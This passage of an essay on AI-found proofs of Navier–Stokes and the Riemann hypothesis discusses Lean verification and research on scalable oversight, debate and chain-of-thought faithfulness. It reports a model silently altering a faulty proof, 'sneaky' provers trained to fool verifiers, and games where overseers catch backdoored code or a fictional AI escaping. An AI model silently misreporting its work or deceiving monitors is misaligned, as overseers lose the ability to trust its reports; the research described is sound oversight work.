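- The theorem may not be the one they wanted. Suppose a model sets out to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but the statement leaves out the word "primes". The file will pass, because infinitely many pairs of *numbers* obviously differ by two.
- The proof may assume something it should have proved. Lean lets users add axioms of their own, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step.
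- The kernel may have a bug.

A program can list every added axiom and every "sorry". Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, and these kernels are unlikely to share a bug. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a paper in ordinary language describes the same proof, or how anyone found the proof. A Lean proof fully justifies its theorem, but it is not a process explanation. Unlike the prover's answers in the graph protocol, it contains the reasons the theorem is true, so people who study it may learn them.

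### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that blow-up can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At OpenAI's public prices, the tokens would have cost $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and Lean code, which Lean accepted.

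The mathematicians NPR spoke to mostly believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

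These papers are hard to read partly because people rushed to compete. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were getting close to solving Navier–Stokes with AI tools. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster also says OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish his own results, which relied heavily on AI, before he was happy with the writing.

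In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, blow-up with no outside force. The proof in their 79-page paper depended on a numerical certificate they hadn't yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

### A paper that doesn't match its Lean proof

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the argument in OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they differ. OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of the paper's results, so a reader might assume that Lean has checked the argument in the paper.

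They show how this can happen with the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative if *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

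The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper is harder to spot. At one point the paper solves an equation N*φ* = *F*. Here *F* is a known pattern that repeats in two directions, like wallpaper, and averages zero. N*φ* is the rate at which an unknown pattern, *φ*, changes along a fixed slanting direction. The paper has to show that *φ* stays within bounds if *F* and enough of its derivatives do. (The first derivative is how fast *F* changes, the second is how fast that rate changes, and so on.) The argument goes roughly like this:

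1. Split *F* into simple waves. The number of waves with a frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*.
2. To solve the equation, divide each wave by a certain number. That number is never zero but can be small, so the division may make a wave up to about *r* times larger.
3. If four derivatives of *F* stay within bounds, a wave of frequency *r* is no larger than about 1/*r*⁴. After the division, it is no larger than about 1/*r*³.
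4. About *r* waves of that size add up to 1/*r*² at each frequency. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, is finite, so *φ* stays within bounds.

With three derivatives, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, so this argument needs four. The Lean code assumes five, so it doesn't show that four are enough. The division uses up one derivative, as in the paper, but the code then applies a general-purpose result that uses up another four. To bound *m* derivatives of *φ* as well, the paper needs *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* and the code needs *m* + 5.

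The paper's bound seems to follow from the steps above, so this mismatch looks harmless, but Lean hasn't checked that bound. In another passage, the code proves a different inequality from the paper's by a substantially different method, and the two inequalities are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

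Such mismatches are likely whenever a system's only goal is to get a proof past Lean. The system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it, but nothing checks that the code still follows the written reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to find another argument, so a successful check can conceal the error. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem. But their argument concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

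A reader of OpenAI's paper can therefore be confident of the theorem but has to judge the explanation for herself.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula predicts that about 37.6 billion of the first trillion whole numbers are prime. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that this prediction is off by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on the formula's error, however high one counts. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function's zeros, the inputs for which the function equals zero. Apart from the negative even numbers, every zero lies in a strip where one coordinate, the real part, is between 0 and 1. The closer the zeros come to the edge of the strip, the larger the formula's errors can be. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its middle line, where the real part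 is exactly 1/2.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that it attributed to an unreleased model. One claimed to prove a "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) explains that mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a border region that keeps getting narrower along the critical strip. Specialists who reviewed the proof generally agreed that it was correct, but Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that some of OpenAI's other papers needed correction or withdrawal.

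On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no paper. His first readers had no map of the proof's statements and how they depend on one another. Volunteers who had earlier worked on formalizing the prime number theorem had such a map, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "blueprint".

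The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a human-written statement of the hypothesis, only a few lines long. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe that work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Because the statement predates the proof, nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement.

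Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of these took about three minutes and 15 seconds, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The certified theorems also include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it.

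Maynard was already 98 or 99 percent confident before this, according to a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He warned that people have to make sure a Lean proof proves what they want it to, which is the reason for comparing it with Mathlib's statement.

### What Alpöge could explain

Alpöge gives some account of how he and Claude found the proof. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. To show that an equation has few solutions, you can construct, for example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 that isn't zero everywhere and has every solution as a root ten times over. This polynomial has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so the equation has at most 100 solutions.

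Counting repeated roots relies on calculus, which doesn't carry over to whole numbers. Alpöge instead uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. He says he chose the general setting and Claude suggested the length of the chain, about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. For the first trillion numbers, that would be a million lifts.

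However, he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he drew his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Mint quotes him as saying he released the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Lean checked only the proof, so its result doesn't make his account any more reliable.

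Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, said that releasing a proof one doesn't fully understand is "frankly completely outrageous". He supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who was working on a rival proof. Still, Alpöge was in much the same position as an overseer. He knew the subject well and had chosen the approach, but by the end he couldn't follow his collaborator's work.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

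Alpöge wrote that an ordinary-language version had reached more than 250,000 pages. Many newspapers repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologized. He also acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments (Techno-Science, 2026).

Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, written with Claude. Both prove the same five main theorems. Meanwhile, mathematicians and their AI assistants were trying to explain the proof in ordinary language.

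| Version or guide | Length | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Alpöge and Claude |
| Guide to the proof, second version, 22 November | 265 pages | Michael Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini |
| Readable Lean version, 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Sernau and colleagues, with Claude |
| Compact Lean version, 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Sernau and colleagues, with Claude |
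| Exposition by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | The project, with substantial help from AI |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | Naskręcki, with substantial help from AI |

The compact version is about 230 times shorter than the original, though its line count excludes comments and blank lines. On 26 November, Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced that he had finished checking it and that the software had found no errors. This was another test of the logic and doesn't mean that he had read and understood 76,000 lines.

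According to the Czech site Root.cz, Rubinstein had also outlined the main argument in 15 steps by the end of November. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, two properties that conflict. In the simplest case, the only whole number divisible by a million and strictly between minus a million and a million is zero. An outsider can follow this, but a specialist also needs to know how to construct the objects and why the conflict controls the primes.

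The longer documents are meant to supply those details, but nobody had yet given either exposition a full independent review. In the 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide, a central step still relied on 13 hypotheses that the guide didn't prove. Lean has accepted the whole proof, so these gaps were only in the explanation.

On 29 November, another group, Axiom Math, announced an extension of the method to a broader class of functions. An independent check found that the code compiles but takes three outside results as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the theorems they stand for. Mathematicians normally have to understand a method before they can extend it, but if AI did most of this work, the extension doesn't show that any person understands the original.

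### Bad writing, needless length and difficult ideas

Mathematicians who complain that they can't follow an AI proof may mean that it is badly written, that it is longer than it needs to be, or that its ideas are hard.

Bad writing is the easiest problem to identify, because a better writer can remove it. OpenAI's paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long. Maksym Radziwiłł, an expert on the subject at New York University, said the company's papers on the hypothesis were horribly written and that any journal would reject them immediately. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later he said he had condensed the argument to half a page. The half page presumably relies on much that his colleagues already know, so it wouldn't help most other readers. OpenAI released a second manuscript with a slightly weaker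 result (no zeros above 11/12). *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that people had edited this one for readability.

Needless length was a large part of the trouble with the Riemann proof. A search for a proof tends to leave behind detours and duplicates, so the first version to pass Lean may be far from the shortest. Thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's prediction that others would simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". But shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it clearer. Sernau and colleagues' readable version is about four times as long as their compact one, presumably because readers benefit from material that Lean doesn't need.

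Some of the difficulty would remain in even the best-written version of the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao says it seems to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that connects distant parts of mathematics. Filippo Nuccio, another mathematician, says it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of that, so most specialists would have to learn a lot before they could follow the whole argument.

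However, the proof's outline relies on elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, which people have studied for well over a century. The pessimistic argument depends on machines using concepts that people lack, and these descriptions of the proof contain no clear example. Like many of AlphaZero's chess concepts, the proof seems to combine known ideas in a way that people hadn't tried. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case for explanation, because Claude, unlike AlphaZero, learned from human writing and had to state its proof in terms of Mathlib's definitions.

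Tao thinks AI proofs lack the knowledge people gain by working on a problem for years, such as which approaches fail and why, and which steps matter most. He calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, and says a machine's proof can pass every check without it. He thinks better editing alone may not supply it. Much of it is tacit, and readers usually pick it up from the way an author writes or from talking to her.

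A record of an AI's failed attempts might contain some of this knowledge, but somebody would have to extract it. If OpenAI kept everything its agents wrote about Navier–Stokes, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read it all, assuming a token is about three-quarters of a word.

Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He told the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026 that AI and Lean speed up finding and checking but can't do the other three alone. Later work on the Riemann proof suggests that AI can also speed up explanation, at least when specialists direct it. Rubinstein had a 265-page draft two days after the proof appeared. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales says he asks a model for the new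 ideas and general picture in an AI paper, then tries to fill in the details himself, instead of reading the paper directly.

Kerr's method has a safeguard, because a reader who fills in the details will probably notice if the model's overview makes no sense. But she may not notice if the overview describes a different valid proof from the one Lean checked. That would matter little to someone who only wants to know why the theorem is true, but it would mislead someone studying how Claude's proof works.

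### Company interests and the prize

Both companies gain from these results. Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, while the share price was falling towards the initial offering price. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which endorsed the certification, also has a possible conflict of interest. It says on its website that the largest donation it has received came in July 2026 from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

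These interests hardly affect the case for the theorem, since anyone with a good enough computer can download the code and check it. They matter more for claims that can't be tested in Lean. Alpöge's statement that Claude "far outpaced" him is an Anthropic employee's account of an Anthropic product. It may well be accurate, but outsiders can't rerun the collaboration to see how much it depended on his guidance. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

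Outsiders can check even less when a company withholds a proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

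The Clay Institute hasn't awarded the Riemann prize. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported that the institute hadn't decided whether to give the prize to Alpöge. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". They require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years to pass after that, and mathematicians to generally accept it, so the institute couldn't consider an award before late 2028. The same rules apply to Navier–Stokes. Lean can help persuade mathematicians to accept a proof, but the rules don't require anyone to understand it.

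### Proofs by people

Mathematicians had previously accepted proofs that nobody could check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and left the tedious work of checking each one to a computer. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave no simple reason why four colours suffice. But Appel and Haken had devised the strategy themselves and could explain why those arrangements covered every map. In the Riemann proof, by contrast, Claude supplied some of the main ideas, and people are still working out how they fit together.

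Human experts can also produce work that almost nobody else can check. In 2020, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked people who formalize mathematics to test one of his proofs by computer. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* says nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. After half a year, the formalizers found that the proof was correct. Scholze could already explain his ideas, so he needed the computer only to be sure that they worked.

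Masullo's rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the closest comparison. He spent almost 12 years on it and didn't use AI. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released the 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Masullo said the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Conrad, who spent months studying it, found it credible and without major gaps, but many other specialists are withholding judgment, partly because an earlier attempt of Masullo's failed.

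Masullo's draft, a human proof of the same theorem, is also extremely long and unfinished as an explanation. If the draft is correct, a reader who gets stuck can ask Masullo why he took a particular step, and he will probably know. A reader of Alpöge's proof can be nearly certain that the step is valid, but may have to ask Claude what it is for, and has no tool like Lean to check the answer. Members of the Lean community have begun discussing how to formalize Masullo's draft too.

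## Whether explanations get worse as the gap in ability grows

The people working through Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis include some of the world's best number theorists, and later systems may be much further ahead of their readers. The pessimistic argument suggests that explanations will get worse as this capability gap grows, meaning the difference in ability between the system that gives an explanation and the overseer who receives it. They could get worse in three ways:

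- Coverage falls if the explanation conveys a smaller share of the system's competence.
- Accuracy falls if more of what the explanation conveys about the system is false.
- Sufficiency fails if the overseer can no longer make the right decision with the explanation's help.

Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a chess program relies on 20 ideas and its commentary teaches 10 of them, while its successor relies on 100 and teaches 20. The commentary now covers a fifth of the program's ideas instead of half, but students learn twice as many, and all of them may be true. Either commentary would satisfy a tournament official who only wants to know whether the program looked up its moves in a database.

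*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of an explanation's accuracy doesn't establish its sufficiency, or the reverse. In one of its tests, a monitor read a model's chain of thought and correctly identified when a hint had changed the answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test didn't show that the chain of thought had helped. A fair test of sufficiency has to compare the overseer's decisions with and without the explanation.

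### What a weaker reader can take away

Researchers can estimate an explanation's coverage by measuring how much of the gap between an overseer's unaided score and the system's score it closes. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles went from matching 25% of its moves to matching 47%. If that gain is real, the examples closed 22 of the 75 points between the players and the program, or about 29%. Researchers could test whether coverage falls as the gap grows by teaching similar players from progressively stronger programs and comparing the shares, but none of the teaching experiments with people did this.

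Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test with language models as the readers. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave two much weaker models longer and longer opening portions of a chain and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. A high average success rate means the text supplies what a weaker reader needs.

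More accurate models tended to write less helpful text (a correlation of −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third for accuracy, came first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, with about the same accuracy, came third. The rank correlation between the 12 models' overall results is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The models' writing habits seem to matter more than their ability. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 write at length and repeat themselves.

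Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether solutions were correct. In mathematics, the judges did better when the solutions came from models whose text had scored well for helpfulness. In graduate-level science, this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the weak models lacked facts they could not work out by reasoning. Similarly, a human overseer who lacks background in a subject may gain little from seeing every step.

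Coverage could also fall because some knowledge has no short explanation. Computers have solved chess endgames with only a few pieces by checking every possibility, and some of the wins take dozens of moves that no grandmaster can explain. The only explanation may be that every alternative fails. But checking every possibility works only because so few pieces are left. In larger problems, such as designing a drug, even a superhuman system would have to rely on patterns to rule out most possibilities, and people have a better chance of learning those patterns.

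### Olah's curve

Whether people could learn those patterns depends on how a network's concepts change as it improves. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a prediction by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. Olah expected networks to become harder, then easier, then harder again to understand as they got stronger:

1. Very simple models are easy to understand.
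2. Somewhat stronger networks are confusing, because they don't have the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead.
3. Networks near human level are clearer, because they have learned crisp concepts like the ones people use.
4. Networks beyond human level use increasingly alien concepts.

This was a conjecture, and the last stage is the hardest to test because there are few superhuman networks to examine. AlphaZero offers a little support, but only from one concept in one program. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's score for threats became easier and then harder to read from AlphaZero's network.

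Studies that compare networks with people have found a similar reversal. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that 84 image-recognition networks relied on with the parts people found useful for recognising the object. The most accurate networks matched people less well than some weaker ones did. Oh and Schuler (2023) tested language models against human reading times. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, so a model that predicts words as people do should also predict their reading times. Larger models predicted words better but reading times worse, partly because they had memorised so much text that they predicted even rare names well.

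These results show that networks can become less like people as they improve, but not that their concepts become alien. A model that predicts an obscure name because it was trained on more text than any person has read is using knowledge that anyone could understand. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, which made the networks more accurate. So the growing mismatch came at least partly from the training method and wasn't necessary for better performance.

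Huh and colleagues (2024) make the more hopeful claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They expect this because the networks all model the same reality and few representations work well for many tasks. To test the claim, they checked whether items with similar representations in one network also had similar representations in another. Better language models matched vision models more closely, even though the two were trained on different data. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

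Even if networks converge, they may converge on representations that people don't share. Most of them learn from photographs and text made by people, which could explain part of the agreement. AlphaZero learned without human games, and even its own training runs ended up with different preferences. Convergence would still help overseers, because if a new network represented things much as its predecessor did, researchers could reuse some of their work on the old one instead of labelling thousands of features again.

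### Stated reasoning and model size

Researchers can test whether explanations become less accurate as ability grows by comparing stronger and weaker models on the same tasks. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought. If a model gave the same answer either way, they took this as a sign that its written reasoning came after the fact and was less likely to be faithful.

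On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues then gave the models addition problems to control the difficulty. Larger models relied less on written reasoning for every kind of problem, and each model relied on it less for easier problems. The researchers concluded that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

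*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test on other models, including Llama 2, and questioned whether it measures faithfulness or just accuracy. A model that can already answer correctly will tend to keep its answer, while a weak model that is guessing may change its answer at random. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the models reached their answers.

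The experiment is better evidence that stronger models need to write less down. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought fits this pattern. Lanham and colleagues' models relied more on their text when the sums were harder, so giving stronger systems harder tasks might help an overseer, but only if the tasks are hard for the system and not just for her. A system's written reasoning is least likely to be reliable on tasks that are easy for it and difficult for her, and there will be more of these as the gap grows.

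Later studies haven't found that larger models are consistently less candid. In Young's hint tests on 12 models, size explained about 7% of the variation in how often a model acknowledged the hint that had changed its answer. Two models, both with 32 billion weights, acknowledged the hint 56.3% and 81.0% of the time, so training evidently mattered a lot. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate trend in either direction, and size is only a rough guide to ability.

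*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared ability with monitorability and found a weak and inconsistent relationship. For one small model, better performance went with better monitorability in mathematics but often with worse monitorability in other subjects. For another, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in programming. These results don't support a rule that explanations become less accurate as ability rises. However, the models had only 1.5 and 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

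### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

In an early test of sufficiency, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better on difficult questions than either the model alone or people without help. Later experiments compared debate to help from a single adviser who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

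In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The table gives the share of questions the judges got right.

| What the judge had to go on | Language models as judges | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
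| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Model judges who could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate closed about 62% of the gap to that score, while a single adviser closed only about 13%. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, which is a reason to expect less from unlimited questioning.

Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and use the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges of debates became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, but judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate. So it may be safer to rely on a more capable explainer if an equally capable opponent can challenge it.

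However, these judges were weaker only in that they hadn't read the story. Debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the text, and Khan and colleagues note that without this check a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A superhuman system might instead rely on reasoning that the judge can't follow. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where judge and debaters had the same information. On those questions, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

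*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results differ. In its experiments, one copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The last column shows how much the judge's score improved compared with hearing only from the first copy. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

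| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model's own success rate | Judge's own success rate | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
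| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |

The critic helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps, so a wide gap alone doesn't make explanations insufficient. It helped about as much in the pair with the narrowest gap. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially as the widest gaps all come from one kind of puzzle. These tasks also let a judge test an objection, for instance by running the code on a counterexample, which an overseer often can't do.

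Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known scientific questions, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false belief. After reading a debate, individual judges chose the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so most of the gain only made up for the judges' initial false beliefs. Groups whose votes were weighted reached 65.3%. A single adviser made no significant difference.

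Model judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because companies would like to use models as overseers in place of people, who are slow and expensive.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. The models were compared using Elo ratings, which come from chess. In an ordinary contest, a player rated 400 points higher is favored to win by ten to one. The study also allowed chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The table gives the estimated success rate of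 oversight at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of links.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success rates were much higher in debate than in the other games, but guessing would succeed half the time in a debate. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew. These figures come from lines fitted to the results of single games, and the opponents were deceptive only because people told them to be. Three of the games also have little to do with explanation. The debate results themselves are more hopeful than the extrapolation, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters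 were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

### When a poor explanation is convincing

The simplest way to test sufficiency is to ask overseers whether an explanation helped, or to count how often they approve the system's work. Both measures can rise while the overseer's judgement gets worse. Suppose an old system is right 70% of the time, and its overseer approves 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A new system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations are so persuasive that she approves 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. She now catches only 10% of the system's mistakes, down from 80%. Her decisions are correct 78% of the time instead of 66%, but she could reach 80% by approving everything unread.

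When Kenton and colleagues let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to believe it when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Judges were much better at noticing wrong choices in a debate.

A more capable system may be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither result involved people judging a system's explanation of its own work. But if a system can change what people believe and how they spend their money, an overseer's confidence in its explanations is weak evidence that they are good. Experiments therefore need to include false explanations from equally capable systems and count how many of them people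 accept.

### Systems that explain better as they improve

A stronger system may also be better at explaining. In the tutoring experiments, GPT-4o wrote better guides than human experts, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku wrote worse ones. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. Explanations would then get worse if the difficulty of the work grew faster than the system's skill at explaining it.

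Whether explanations get worse also depends on whether training rewards clarity. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and they eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The cause was the lack of any reward for clarity rather than a gap in ability, since most adults can solve such problems themselves.

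To restore that incentive, Kirchner and colleagues repeated two steps:

1. They trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the larger model to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

In each new round, the verifier also learned from the larger model's latest attempts to fool it. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions as easily as those from before training, and many more of the solutions were correct. The model was still less accurate than the one rewarded only for right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

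Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a system might avoid the tax by working in whatever way works best and then writing a separate solution for people to check. Claude divided the work similarly when it produced shortened versions of the Riemann proof. The separate solution would be a justification but not necessarily a process explanation.

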